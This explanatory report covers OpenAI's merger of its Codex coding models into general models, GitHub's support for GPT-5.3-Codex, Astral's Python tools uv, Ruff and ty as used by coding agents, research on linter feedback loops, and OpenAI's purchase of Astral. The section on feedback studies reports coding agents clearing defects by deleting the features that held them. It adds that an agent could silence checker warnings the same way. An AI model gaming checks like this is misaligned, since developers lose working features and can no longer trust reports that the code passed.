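On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Willison wondered whether a Codex version would follow. Seven weeks later, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 25 April, OpenAI's head of developer experience, Romain Huet, wrote that the company had unified Codex and its main model since GPT-5.4, "so there's no separate coding line anymore". There would be no GPT-5.5-Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* pointed out that Huet was referring to the Codex models, not the agent, which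 OpenAI was still developing.

OpenAI was already retiring its old Codex line. On 22 April it announced that it would remove five Codex models, from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.2-Codex, from the API on 23 July, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software stays supported. The table lists the models OpenAI released after GPT-5.4, except image and voice models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Intended use |
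|---|---|---|
| 17 March | GPT-5.4 mini and nano | Faster, cheaper general work |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | General work, including coding |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | General work, at three levels of ability and cost |
| 7 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Security work by approved customers |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | The hardest general work |
| 8 September | GPT-Rosalind | Biology research by approved organisations |
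| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | General work |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Complex coding and professional work |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Images, computer use and writing |
| 30 October | GPT-6 Rosalind | Biology research by approved organisations |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Finding security flaws and checking repairs |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | The hardest projects (Astra) and everyday work (Sol) |

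None of these is a Codex model. The most recent releases, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, reached Codex, the API and ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's agent for office tasks) on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), so developers no longer had to wait for a coding version.

After OpenAI merged the lines, developers no longer had to choose between a coding model and a general one, but they now had to choose between sizes and generations. HexDocs' *Models and Reasoning Configuration*, the documentation for an outside developer's Codex toolkit, lists ten models for the agent, all of them general. Eight have six levels of reasoning effort and two have five, which makes 58 combinations.

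The same documentation mentions an internal model called codex-auto-review, which users cannot select. Judging by its name, it may resemble a feature that OpenAI added to its Agents API in October, in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools. OpenAI may have trained a model for that job or given a general model a separate name and instructions. Either way, codex-auto-review appears to check an agent's work rather than write code.

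It is harder to say whether OpenAI still trains its models for Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessors were trained in the Codex harness, and a general model that works well there probably was too. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra alongside a new way for Codex to keep and retrieve context, so it was clearly developing the model and the agent together. But training in the harness is no longer only for coding, because since September developers have been able to use it through the Agents API to build other kinds of agents, including ones that make spreadsheets and presentations.

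### Security models and Codex-Spark

The security models come closest to an exception, because finding and fixing security flaws is programming work. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Cyber as "purpose-trained", and the technology site 9to5Mac lists a restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, so the security line began with GPT-5.4, the same generation in which the separate coding line ended.

However, OpenAI does not use these models for ordinary secure programming. Its Daybreak programme for approved defenders has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for reviewing code, finding flaws and checking repairs. Daybreak Red, which needs separate approval, provides GPT-5.6 Cyber for riskier work such as confirming that an attack succeeds. A separate model lets OpenAI limit who can use the most dangerous skills, which is unnecessary for most coding.

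Codex-Spark, the small, fast variant of GPT-5.3-Codex, doesn't contradict Huet's statement either, because OpenAI released it three weeks before GPT-5.4. For a time after Huet's statement, OpenAI still offered two older coding models in Codex, Spark and GPT-5.3-Codex, though it had stopped developing new ones.

OpenAI later provided similar speed without a separate coding model. In August it announced Ultrafast mode, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as standard processing. Over the next two months it extended the mode to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can now get very fast replies from a general model that, unlike Spark, also accepts images. Smaller models still cost less to run, and OpenAI offers general ones such as GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens.

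### Where GPT-5.3-Codex lived on

On 18 March, 13 days after GPT-5.4 came out, GitHub chose GPT-5.3-Codex as the first long-term-support model for its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) promised business customers that the model would stay available until 4 February 2027, a year after its launch. GitHub arranged this with OpenAI, which was then promoting GPT-5.4 as the successor.

GPT-5.3-Codex also became Copilot's base model, the one developers get if their employer has not approved any others. It replaced GPT-4.1 in that role on 17 May, according to GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). Three weeks after Huet's statement, a specialist coding model was the default for many companies. The guarantee did not cover individual subscribers.

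GitHub also continued to treat coding and general models as separate lines. When it retired two older models on 1 June, it directed users of GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and users of GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex (GitHub, *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex*, 2026). Microsoft also sold GPT-5.3-Codex through Foundry, its service for developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*.

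GitHub justified long-term support mainly by saying that businesses need time for security and safety reviews. Suppose a bank needs four months to check what a model does with confidential code, try it on the bank's own projects and write rules for staff. ChatGPT subscribers had GPT-5.4 in Codex for just under six months, so a bank that began its review on release day would have had less than two months of use before starting again, compared with eight months under a year's guarantee. A company can also keep the instructions and tests it has written around a model's behavior if the model doesn't change.

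GitHub's customers got less than a full year of guaranteed support, because fewer than 11 months remained when GitHub announced the guarantee, and fewer than nine when GPT-5.3-Codex became the base model. In GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models*, the year runs from the announcement of the guarantee, which would extend support to March 2027. But both of GitHub's announcements give the end date as February 2027, so that is the safer date to plan for.

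GitHub also reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had a "significantly high code survival rate" among business customers. Code survival usually means the share of an assistant's code that remains in the project some time later. The measure is useful because developers tend to delete or rewrite poor code, but GitHub gave no figure and no comparison with GPT-5.4. On 18 March, GitHub had less than two weeks of data on GPT-5.4.

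GitHub's choice is therefore good evidence that businesses want a stable model, but weak evidence that they want a specialist. A general model with the same guarantee would serve the bank equally well. OpenAI's general models have usually been the safer choice for stability. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a general model from the API, and three months for a specialised variant. It removed GPT-5.2-Codex from the API about six months after adding it, while GPT-5.2, from the same generation, was still fully supported in late November. GPT-5.3-Codex lasted longer in Copilot because GitHub made a special commitment to it.

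### The case for one model

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Suppose a customer reports that a checkout page shows the wrong total and attaches a screenshot. A coding agent has to read the complaint, study the image, find the relevant code, plan and make a change, test the page in a browser and explain the result. A model trained narrowly on code may do one of these steps very well and fail at another.

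Developers have been adding general skills to their coding models. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.3-Codex the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. Kuaishou still released a model built for coding in 2026, KAT-Coder-V2.5, but its teacher models included ones for general reasoning and general knowledge. The more general skills a coding model needs, the less there is to gain from keeping it separate. Anthropic's leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, is also a general model, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) presents it as a rival to GPT-6.2 Astra on professional work.

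Test results after the merger show no sign that coding suffered. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 77.3% and 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both leads could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 also beat GPT-5.4, with fewer tokens, on OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE test, whose tasks would take a person a median of about 20 hours.

A single line also saves OpenAI work. Every model needs its own training, safety tests and computing capacity, and OpenAI now releases models quickly. In late 2025, it released GPT-5.2-Codex a week after GPT-5.2. In September 2026, it released GPT-6.1 Sol exactly a week after GPT-6 Sol. On the 2025 schedule, a coding version of GPT-6 Sol would have come out the same day as GPT-6.1 Sol and been based on the older model.

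Products that share a model also share its faults. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed an error that had made both models worse at understanding images, which affected computer use in Codex as well as work in the API. One repair fixed the problem in both products, but a separate Codex model might not have had it.

### The case for specialists

Developers can train a specialist model on only one kind of work, so training on other skills doesn't make it worse at that work. It may also need fewer tokens, as GPT-5-Codex did on simple requests. That reduction was larger than any OpenAI has reported for a general model in Codex.

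In spring 2026, cost was a good reason to prefer GPT-5.3-Codex, which used fewer credits per task than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on the same Codex tasks, but The Decoder estimated that API costs still rose by about 20% overall. In the forum thread where KenkoGeek had asked for GPT-5.3-Codex back, another user complained of "token bloat" in the newer models and called the old one the most reliable for work on an existing codebase.

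GPT-5.3-Codex had lost its price advantage by autumn. In July, Sam Altman said that GPT-5.6 Sol was 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Lower prices followed in September. The bug fix in the earlier cost example costs 25.4 cents on GPT-5.3-Codex. On the general model, GPT-6.1 Sol, it costs 21.5 cents, or 24 cents if OpenAI charges its higher rate for storing text in the cache on all the new input. GPT-6.1 Sol would have to use at least 6% more tokens to cost as much as GPT-5.3-Codex.

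GPT-6.2 Sol has the same prices for input, cached input and output. OpenAI reported that Sol came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America. Developers who want cheap, capable coding therefore no longer need a specialist model.

But these comparisons are between new general models and a specialist model from February. A fairer test would compare GPT-6 Sol with a version of it that had extra training in code, but OpenAI has not released one. Such a model might well use fewer tokens or score higher on coding. Huet's decision shows only that OpenAI did not think the likely gain was worth a separate line.

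Specialized coding models lasted longest in code review, where OpenAI was still using GPT-5.3-Codex in late 2026. GitHub similarly kept GPT-5.2-Codex in Copilot's code review when it retired the model everywhere else. Neither company explained its choice, but code review is a narrow, repetitive task that needs few general skills, and a sudden change in what the model flags would disrupt teams that rely on it.

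## What do Astral's tools do, and how can a coding agent use them?

Astral makes three main tools for Python programmers. uv is a package manager, which finds, installs and records the libraries (reusable code, usually written by other people) that a project needs. Ruff is a linter, which checks source code for likely errors and style faults without running it. ty is a type checker, which looks for values used in ways their types don't allow, such as adding a number to text. In *Presto Python*, Vervloesem (2026) credits the three with much of the recent change in Python development. All three run in the terminal and print results as text, so Codex can use them like any other command.

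### uv: finding versions that work together

A Python project usually depends on libraries that depend on other libraries. Two of them may need different versions of the same library, but Python allows only one version of each library in an environment, so uv has to find a set of versions that all work together. Cargo, Rust's package manager, can install both versions of the shared library, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *how uv solves dependencies so fast*.

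Astral's *Resolution* gives the example of a project that needs two libraries, foo and bar, each available in versions 1.0.0 and 2.0.0. The older versions need nothing else, but foo 2.0.0 requires version 2.0.0 of a third library, lib, while bar 2.0.0 requires lib 1.0.0. The project therefore can't use the newest version of both foo and bar.

uv handles conflicts like this with an algorithm called PubGrub. Under the rules in Astral's *Resolver internals*, the search would go as follows if the project lists foo first:

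1. uv picks the newest foo, 2.0.0, which adds a requirement for lib 2.0.0.
2. Exact requirements take priority over loose ones, so uv picks lib 2.0.0 next.
3. uv tries bar 2.0.0, but this needs lib 1.0.0.
4. uv traces the conflict to foo 2.0.0 and bar 2.0.0 and records that the project can't use them together.
5. uv keeps foo 2.0.0 and tries bar 1.0.0, which has no requirements.

The result is foo 2.0.0, lib 2.0.0 and bar 1.0.0. If the project listed bar first, the same steps would lead to bar 2.0.0, lib 1.0.0 and foo 1.0.0, which is just as valid.

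The record made in step 4 saves work in larger projects because uv rules out an incompatible pair once, whereas a simpler program might keep retrying it with different versions of everything else. If no combination works, uv uses these records to write an error message naming the libraries that conflict. A coding agent can respond by relaxing one of the requirements.

In the worst case, the search could still take a very long time. *dependency resolution methods* (2026) cites a 2005 proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Real projects are much easier. Most need no backtracking, and the slowest part for uv is loading information about the available packages. uv reduces this work by assuming that every build of a version has the same requirements. NumPy 2.3.2, for example, has 73 builds for different computers and Python versions,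 and uv makes one request for their requirements instead of 73.

uv writes the chosen versions to a lockfile, `uv.lock`, which works on Windows, macOS and Linux. If a library needs different versions on different systems, uv splits the search and records each result. It keeps the locked versions from then on, unless a new requirement conflicts with them or the developer asks for an upgrade. This is useful when an agent adds a library to a project. The other libraries normally stay the same, so if a test then fails, an unrelated upgrade is unlikely to be the cause.

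Finally, uv installs the locked versions in a virtual environment, a folder that keeps one project's libraries separate from other projects' libraries. It also keeps downloaded files in a shared cache, so a second project that needs the same version doesn't have to download it again. Codex has no network access by default, so it may need the developer's permission to install a library that isn't in the cache.

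### Ruff: checking the structure of the code

Ruff parses each file into a syntax tree, which represents the program as nested parts. A function, for example, is a branch with its arguments and body statements below it. Ruff then applies its rules to the tree. To find unused imports, it compares the names the file imports with the names used in the rest of the code. This is more reliable than searching the text, where the same word might appear in a comment.

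Developers choose which groups of rules to apply. `E` and `F` cover basic style faults and errors, `I` covers import order, `B` likely bugs, and `UP` outdated syntax. `ruff check --fix` repairs some faults automatically, for example by deleting an unused import, and `ruff format` tidies spacing and line breaks. An agent that runs both commands doesn't have to use tokens to make these small corrections itself.

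### ty: working out the type of each value

ty works out what type of value each part of a program can hold. If `prices` is a list of numbers, then `sum(prices)` must be a number. If `discount` can be a number or `None`, Python's value for "nothing", ty reports an error when the code multiplies by it without first dealing with the `None` case. Inside a branch that begins with `if discount is not None`, ty treats it as a number.

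Developers help a type checker by adding annotations, notes in the code about the types they expect. *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) cites research that attributes more than 30% of Python defects to type errors, but warns that annotations can go out of date when the code changes. A type checker may then report an error in correct code, and an agent that relies on the outdated annotation might break the code by changing it to match.

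ty also avoids repeating work. It divides checking into small computations and tracks which ones depend on which parts of the code. If a developer changes the type of value that a function returns, ty rechecks the places that use the function and leaves unrelated code alone. Astral designed ty from the start to be both a command-line checker and a language server, a program that stays running and supplies an editor with errors, completions and links to definitions.

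Astral published these speeds with ty's beta release in December 2025. It ran the tests on an Apple M4 chip.

| Astral's test | ty | Pyrefly | Pyright | mypy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of the Home Assistant project, without a cache | 2.19 s | 5.32 s | 19.62 s | 45.66 s |
| Recheck in the language server after an edit to one central PyTorch file | 4.7 ms | 2.38 s | 386 ms | – |

A chart in the same announcement gives slightly different times for the PyTorch test, including 4.5 milliseconds for ty. ty ran the full check about 9 times as fast as Pyright and 21 times as fast as mypy, near the low end of Astral's general claim of 10 to 60 times.

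There is little independent evidence of the tools' speed. Willison (2025), in *astral-sh/ty*, timed an early version of ty in May 2025 at 0.109 seconds on his own project, sqlite-utils, but did not time any other checker. ty also printed "a ton of errors" for that mature project, and an agent would use up tokens reading such a list. Astral's *Next-gen Python tooling* tests Ruff's speed on the source code of CPython, the standard version of Python. It also quotes a software founder who called Ruff "nearly 1000x faster", but does not give the conditions.

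A faster full check helps an agent. Twenty checks of Home Assistant would take about 44 seconds with ty and 15 minutes with mypy at the speeds above, although mypy's cache would shorten the later ones. The recheck times matter less, because they apply only to a language server that stays running, and an agent that runs `ty check` starts a new process each time. Even with a language server, a recheck that takes 4.7 milliseconds instead of 386 would barely speed up an agent, because the model often takes several seconds to produce its next command.

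### One task, from the edit to the tests

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add an optional discount to a function that totals an order. The agent writes this version:

```python
import math

def order_total(prices: list[float], discount: float | None = None) -> float:
    total = sum(prices)
    return total - total * discount
```

It then runs the function and the checks in the project's uv environment. Each command starts with `uv run` so that it uses the project's own libraries.

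| Command | Result | The agent's next step |
|---|---|---|
| `uv run python`, with prices of 40 and 60 and a discount of 0.1 | 90.0 | Continue, because the answer looks right |
| `uv run ruff check .` | Unused import: `math` | Delete the import, or let Ruff do it |
| `uv run ty check` | `discount` may be `None`, which Python can't multiply | Replace `discount` with `(discount or 0)` |
| `uv run pytest` | A test expected 90 but got −900 | Divide the discount by 100 |

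The trial run missed all three faults because it covered only one case. Ruff found the unused import but not the problem with `None`, since it doesn't work out types as ty does. A test without a discount would also have exposed that problem, but ty found it without needing a test.

Only the test could reveal the third fault. The developer's test uses 10 to mean 10%, while the agent had assumed that 10% would be 0.1. Both are valid numbers, so neither Ruff nor ty has anything to report. If the agent had written the test itself, it might have repeated its mistake there and passed. After the repair, the last line of the function reads:

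```python
    return total - total * (discount or 0) / 100
```

The agent should now run all three checks again, because a repair can introduce new faults.

### Does this feedback improve the code?

Models can clear most of a checker's warnings, but studies disagree on whether the resulting programs work better. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 470 Python tasks. They sent its code back for up to ten rounds with reports from Pylint, a linter, and Bandit, a security checker, keeping a new version only if it scored at least as well as the one before.

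In the best setups, the share of programs with readability warnings fell from more than 80% to 11%, and the share with security warnings fell from more than 40% to 13%. The share of correct programs rose from roughly 37% to 47%. However, the researchers also told the model which tests had failed, so the gains can't be credited to the checkers alone. The share of programs with faults that Pylint classes as errors, which are the most likely to stop a program from working, fell by only 5 to 7 points.

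Feedback works well when it identifies a clear fault and its location. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that access to a compiler, which translates code and reports mistakes, cut undefined references by 86.8% and syntax errors by 75.5%. Ruff can report similar faults in Python, so it is useful to run it before the tests.

There is less evidence on type checkers. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a model adds annotations, mypy checks them, and the model corrects the errors. The loop is meant to produce annotations that pass mypy, which doesn't ensure that the program does what the user wants. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites a GitHub report that most compilation failures in model-written code are type errors. This suggests that models make the kind of mistake ty looks for, but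 it doesn't show how much ty would help.

Feedback can also make working code worse. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,061 working programs in C++, Python and Java and asked models to remove linter warnings without changing what the programs did. Given the list of warnings, GPT-5.4 mini cut warnings by 90.4% in the programs that still worked, but only 68.3% of all the programs still passed their tests. When it was asked for improvements without the list, 95.4% passed, but the net cut in warnings was only 45.4%. The list helped the model find what to change, but also led it to make more changes than it could handle safely.

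GPT-5.4 mini also broke more programs when there were more warnings to fix. It kept 82.1% of programs working when there was one warning and 63.9% when there were more than ten. Two further rounds of feedback removed more warnings but lowered the overall pass rate by 1.6 percentage points. About two-thirds of the warnings concerned style, so the repairs often risked breaking a working program for a cosmetic gain. A developer can reduce this risk by turning on fewer rules and having the agent run the tests after each group of repairs.

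Automatic fixers weren't fully safe either. Deng and colleagues ran `ruff --fix` on the Python programs and similar tools on those in the other two languages. Only 76.3% of the programs still passed, and the tools removed 25.9% of the warnings. These figures combine all three languages, so they don't measure Ruff alone. The Python warnings also came from Pylint, which has some rules that Ruff can't fix.

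The benefits look even smaller after accounting for the extra computation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies and retested ten techniques on four models. An analyser loop calls the model several times, so Kadam compared it with a simpler method that uses the same number of calls to write several versions and picks the best. The loop did better only on the number of issues that its own analyser counted. An AI judge rated the loop's code lower with every model.

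Kadam's results on correctness were mixed. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the loop lowered the share of correct answers by up to 9.94 percentage points for the two strongest models, compared with a single attempt. But the models had probably seen those problems in training. On problems from programming contests held after the models were trained, none of the techniques made a clear difference. A clean linter report is therefore not good evidence that the code is correct.

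The most favourable study, *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), looked at project-specific rules. It planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. The defects included database code that imports part of a website, and a new command without the test that the project requires. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tried to repair each change five times alone and five times with reports from a commercial checker called CodeAssure. The table shows the share of attempts in which all the defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

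| Model in Claude Code | Alone | With the checker's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Ruff and ty would probably not produce gains like these. When a defect was visible from the code alone, such as a call that still used a function's old name, the models repaired it without help in at least 14 of 15 attempts. The large gains came from rules that the code doesn't reveal. Nine free tools with their standard settings, including common linters and compilers, found only 8 of the 31 defects. Wynter's company also sells CodeAssure. The agents couldn't compile code or run tests, so outside feedback was more valuable than it would be in normal use of Codex.

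Wynter also found that agents sometimes removed a defect by deleting the feature that contained it. CodeAssure normally warns about this. With that warning turned off, the agents deleted features in 17 to 29 of 125 attempts, depending on the model. An agent could also clear warnings from Ruff or ty by deleting the code that causes them, but a test of the missing feature would fail.

Combining several kinds of feedback seems better than relying on one. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 63.6% of faulty programs with mixed feedback and 57.9% with only test results. The six-point difference is modest, but it supports using checkers alongside tests.

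### Is it better to build the tools into Codex?

When OpenAI announced the purchase in March, Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, agreed that fast linting and type checking could help an agent write better code. But he was "not convinced" that building the tools into the agent would work meaningfully better than telling it when to run them. A developer can already give Codex that instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file of guidance for coding agents. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* tells users to put their own code-review rules there. For the discount task, the file would need only one sentence listing the three checks.

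Codex also seems to know the tools well. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy*, asked Codex and Claude Code open questions about Python tools, such as how best to manage a project's dependencies. Across 630 responses, Ruff or uv was the first choice 75% of the time. Codex chose Ruff in 45% of its answers and uv in 28%, close to Claude Code's 49% and 28%, so OpenAI did not need to own the tools for its agent to choose them. Some questions asked for the "best" or "fastest" tool, which probably favoured Astral, and the answers don't show whether the agents would run the tools at the right moment.

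ty was an exception. In a sample answer, Codex recommended Microsoft's Pyright and called ty promising but still in beta. A built-in ty could therefore change what Codex does more than a built-in Ruff or uv would.

Instructions have drawbacks too. Wynter cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files such as `AGENTS.md` did not generally improve an agent's success and raised its costs by more than 20%. But Willison's alternative requires agents to follow instructions, and in that research they did. A short rule to run three commands should also cost less than a long project guide.

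Integration could offer more if it gave Codex access to ty's language server. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes how an agent can use such a server to navigate a codebase, as a programmer does in an editor. A text search for `total` might return hundreds of unrelated lines, while a language server can find the uses of one particular variable. However, Codex may rarely use the server even if it has access. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that agents with a free choice use grep, a text-search command, and rarely query a language server. One suggested reason is that their training data contains many examples of people using grep and almost none of programs querying a language server.

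OpenAI could address this because it both trains the models and builds the agent. It has trained Codex models inside the agent's harness and could train them to use ty in the same way, rewarding a model for completing tasks in which the language server helps. A developer can't do that with an instruction file. This is the best argument against Willison's view, but it depends on training that OpenAI has not announced. None of the studies above tests whether building tools into an agent works better than instructing it to run the same tools, so his doubt remains reasonable.

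There is no known public announcement of a Codex feature built on uv, Ruff or ty between March and late November 2026. In March, OpenAI (2026) said only that it would explore "deeper integrations" after the deal closed. The main integration since then connects two of Astral's own tools. On 13 October, *Bringing uv and ty together* (Sklenka, 2026) introduced an experimental command, `uv check`, which prepares a project's environment, installs its libraries and runs ty. Astral plans to add Ruff to the command later and is still working towards a stable release of ty.

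Codex, Claude Code or any other agent can run `uv check` in the terminal. The command installs the project's libraries before running ty, which may otherwise report missing imports. It also uses the version of ty recorded in the lockfile, so the agent and the developer see the same errors. But installing a library can run code written by strangers. Astral has therefore left automatic setup off by default in code editors, whereas `uv check` installs the libraries as soon as someone runs it. A developer who lets an agent use the command on an unfamiliar project should keep the agent's usual limits on files and network access.

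## What did OpenAI agree to buy, and why?

OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, whose main products, uv, Ruff and ty, it could already use for free. Their permissive licences let anyone copy, change and redistribute the code with few conditions. The purchase gave OpenAI Astral's engineers, control over how the three tools develop, and pyx, a paid service that Astral had recently launched. OpenAI said it wanted Codex to help with all of software development. Gaining Astral's engineers was probably at least as important a reason, and competition with Anthropic's Claude Code helps to explain the timing.

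### The terms, and whether the deal closed

Both companies announced the deal on 19 March 2026. Neither disclosed the price, according to *OpenAI to expand Codex with Astral acquisition amid AI rivalry* (Swagath, 2026). OpenAI said the deal would close subject to the usual conditions, including regulatory approval, and that the companies would remain separate until then. After the deal closed, Astral's staff would join the Codex team.

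The deal had probably closed by mid-June, though neither company is known to have announced its completion. By 15 June, Astral's founder and chief executive, Charlie Marsh, was announcing OpenAI sponsorships. On 19 June, Astral's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer (2026), published a notice that it had "represented Astral in its acquisition by OpenAI". Law firms often publish such notices when a deal is complete, but this one gave no closing date and described the benefits of the purchase in the future tense.

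In late October, Astral's home page still had a banner reading "Astral to join OpenAI as part of the Codex team". It linked to the March announcement, so Astral may simply have left it up. *ty 1.0* (Marsh, 2026), posted on 1 December, is better evidence of whether the purchase had closed. Marsh reported the results of moving OpenAI's code to the ty type checker as something done "internally", while still writing "At Astral, we build" elsewhere in the post. That would fit a completed purchase in which Astral kept its name.

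### Free tools and one paid service

Marsh founded Astral in 2022 and launched it publicly in April 2023, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. Swagath reports that the Brooklyn-based company raised $4 million at its launch in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, led by the venture capital firm Accel. Accel also led the next round and Andreessen Horowitz the one after that, according to Marsh's farewell to his investors in Astral's announcement. Willison could find no earlier announcement of either round. He assumed that the investors would exchange their stakes for shares in OpenAI, and wondered how much they had influenced the decision to sell.

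By then Astral's tools were very popular. Willison cites 126 million downloads of uv in one month, two years after its release. The number of users is much smaller, because automated systems often download a tool again each time they test a program. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires open-source Python tooling startup Astral* (2026) puts that number at several million developers.

Astral's tools were popular but free, so they didn't bring in money. Astral planned to earn some from pyx, a package registry it released in beta in August 2025 (Gooding, 2025, *Astral Launches pyx*). A package registry is a server from which a package manager such as uv downloads libraries. Most Python developers use the public registry, PyPI, but companies also need somewhere to keep libraries they don't want to publish.

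Astral designed pyx to supply both kinds. A company could use it to block packages that were very new or had known security flaws. pyx could also choose the build of an AI library such as PyTorch that matched the company's graphics chips. Mismatched builds were a common cause of failed installations. Astral's *Introducing pyx* named three early customers, Ramp, Intercom and fal, and called the registry the first part of a larger platform. Willison (2025) thought this was sensible because Astral could earn money from a separate service without distorting the free tools.

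Neither company mentioned pyx when they announced the acquisition. SiliconANGLE suggested that pyx might give OpenAI a new source of revenue, while Willison doubted that it made sense inside OpenAI. Willison seems to have been right. In mid-June, Astral's *The next step in Python packaging* still invited companies to get in touch about pyx. By 1 September, Cloudsmith, a competing registry, was advertising for pyx's customers. Its *Migrate from pyx (Astral)* said that Astral had announced it was winding down the hosted version.

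Cloudsmith's report that pyx is closing is probably accurate, because pyx customers could easily check it. However, Cloudsmith has an interest in telling those customers to leave, and Astral's own notice has not been found. The report gives no closing date and does not explain whether OpenAI will reuse the technology. The closure makes income from pyx an unlikely reason for the purchase.

Marsh gave a different reason for selling. He had started Astral to make programming more productive, and now thought he could do the most for that goal by working on AI. He called Codex the "frontier" of AI and software. This does more to explain why he agreed to sell than why OpenAI agreed to buy, and a founder announcing a sale has good reason to praise the buyer.

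### Tools for the whole workflow

OpenAI wanted Codex to plan changes, run tools, check the results and maintain software over time, as well as write code. Astral's tools cover several of those steps.

Codex was growing quickly when OpenAI made this case. In March the company reported more than 2 million weekly users, three times as many as at the start of the year, and a fivefold increase in usage. If both figures cover the same period, usage per user rose by about two-thirds (5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67). OpenAI did not define "usage", so the increase could reflect more tasks, longer tasks or both.

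The number of users more than doubled again by June. Quartz (2026) gives the April figure, and the others come from OpenAI's announcements.

| Date (2026) | Weekly Codex users |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 0.7 million, implied by the March figures |
| 19 March | More than 2 million |
| April | 3 million |
| 18 May | More than 4 million |
| 11 June | More than 5 million |

The June figure is the latest known and is now almost six months old. The two counts may not cover quite the same people, since OpenAI (2026) counted "developers" in May but in June counted everyone who used Codex, including for research and analysis. Astral's tools can't explain the growth, since OpenAI had announced no Codex feature based on them.

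OpenAI's other purchases are better evidence for its stated reason. In 2026 it agreed to buy several companies whose products cover different parts of an agent's work.

| Announced (2026) | Company | Product | Use for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Promptfoo | Security tests for AI systems | Finding weaknesses in the agent itself |
| 19 March | Astral | Python tools | Installing libraries and checking code |
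| 11 June | Ona | Cloud environments | Running long tasks |
| 4 November | Pierre | Code storage and display tools | Saving and reviewing changes |

Promptfoo fits least well, because its software tests AI systems instead of helping people write ordinary programs. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reports that OpenAI bought Promptfoo less than two weeks before the Astral deal and treats both deals as steps towards a full development platform.

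An agent that runs on a developer's own computer stops when the computer shuts down. Ona, a German company formerly called Gitpod, runs agents in sandboxes, isolated cloud environments that stay on, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026). OpenAI plans to let companies host these sandboxes in their own cloud accounts, so that they can control what an agent can reach and record what it does. OpenAI would supply the model and coordinate the work.

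Pierre makes Code Storage, a service where agents can save code and track its history with Git, the program most developers use for this. Pierre reported that one customer, Lovable, had cut the delay in retrieving code by about 70%. Deutscher (2026) writes in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* that observers saw the deal as a challenge to GitHub, which Microsoft owns. OpenAI had already built its own system, Pando, for this work because its engineers and their agents were making so many changes in parallel.

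Together, these products could support a task from start to finish. Suppose a developer asks Codex one evening to update an old Python program. The agent could work overnight in an Ona environment, install newer libraries with uv, check its changes with Ruff and ty, and save each version in Code Storage. In the morning, the developer could review the changed lines in the Codex app. OpenAI has not announced a product that combines all these steps, but the purchases make more sense as parts of such a plan than as separate businesses.

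The Pierre announcement was also clearer about the company's paid service. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026), customers can keep using Code Storage after the deal closes while OpenAI works to bring its features into Codex. OpenAI gave no such assurance about pyx. However, OpenAI did not say how long Code Storage would remain separate, so its customers may eventually have to move as well.

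Codex could already run Astral's tools, which weakens OpenAI's explanation. Ownership matters most if OpenAI adapts the tools to agents. Marsh hinted at such a change to ty in his December post. ty's fast rechecks mainly help people using code editors, but he wrote that Astral plans to use them "beyond the editor". He did not name Codex, but an agent that edits and rechecks the same project many times would be an obvious user.

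### Engineers who know Rust

Astral's tools and Codex's terminal program are both written in Rust, a programming language that is harder to use than Python but produces much faster programs. Willison pointed out that Astral employed some of the best Rust engineers, and suggested that one of them, known as BurntSushi, might be worth the purchase price alone. BurntSushi created ripgrep, a fast text-search tool, and the standard Rust library for matching patterns in text.

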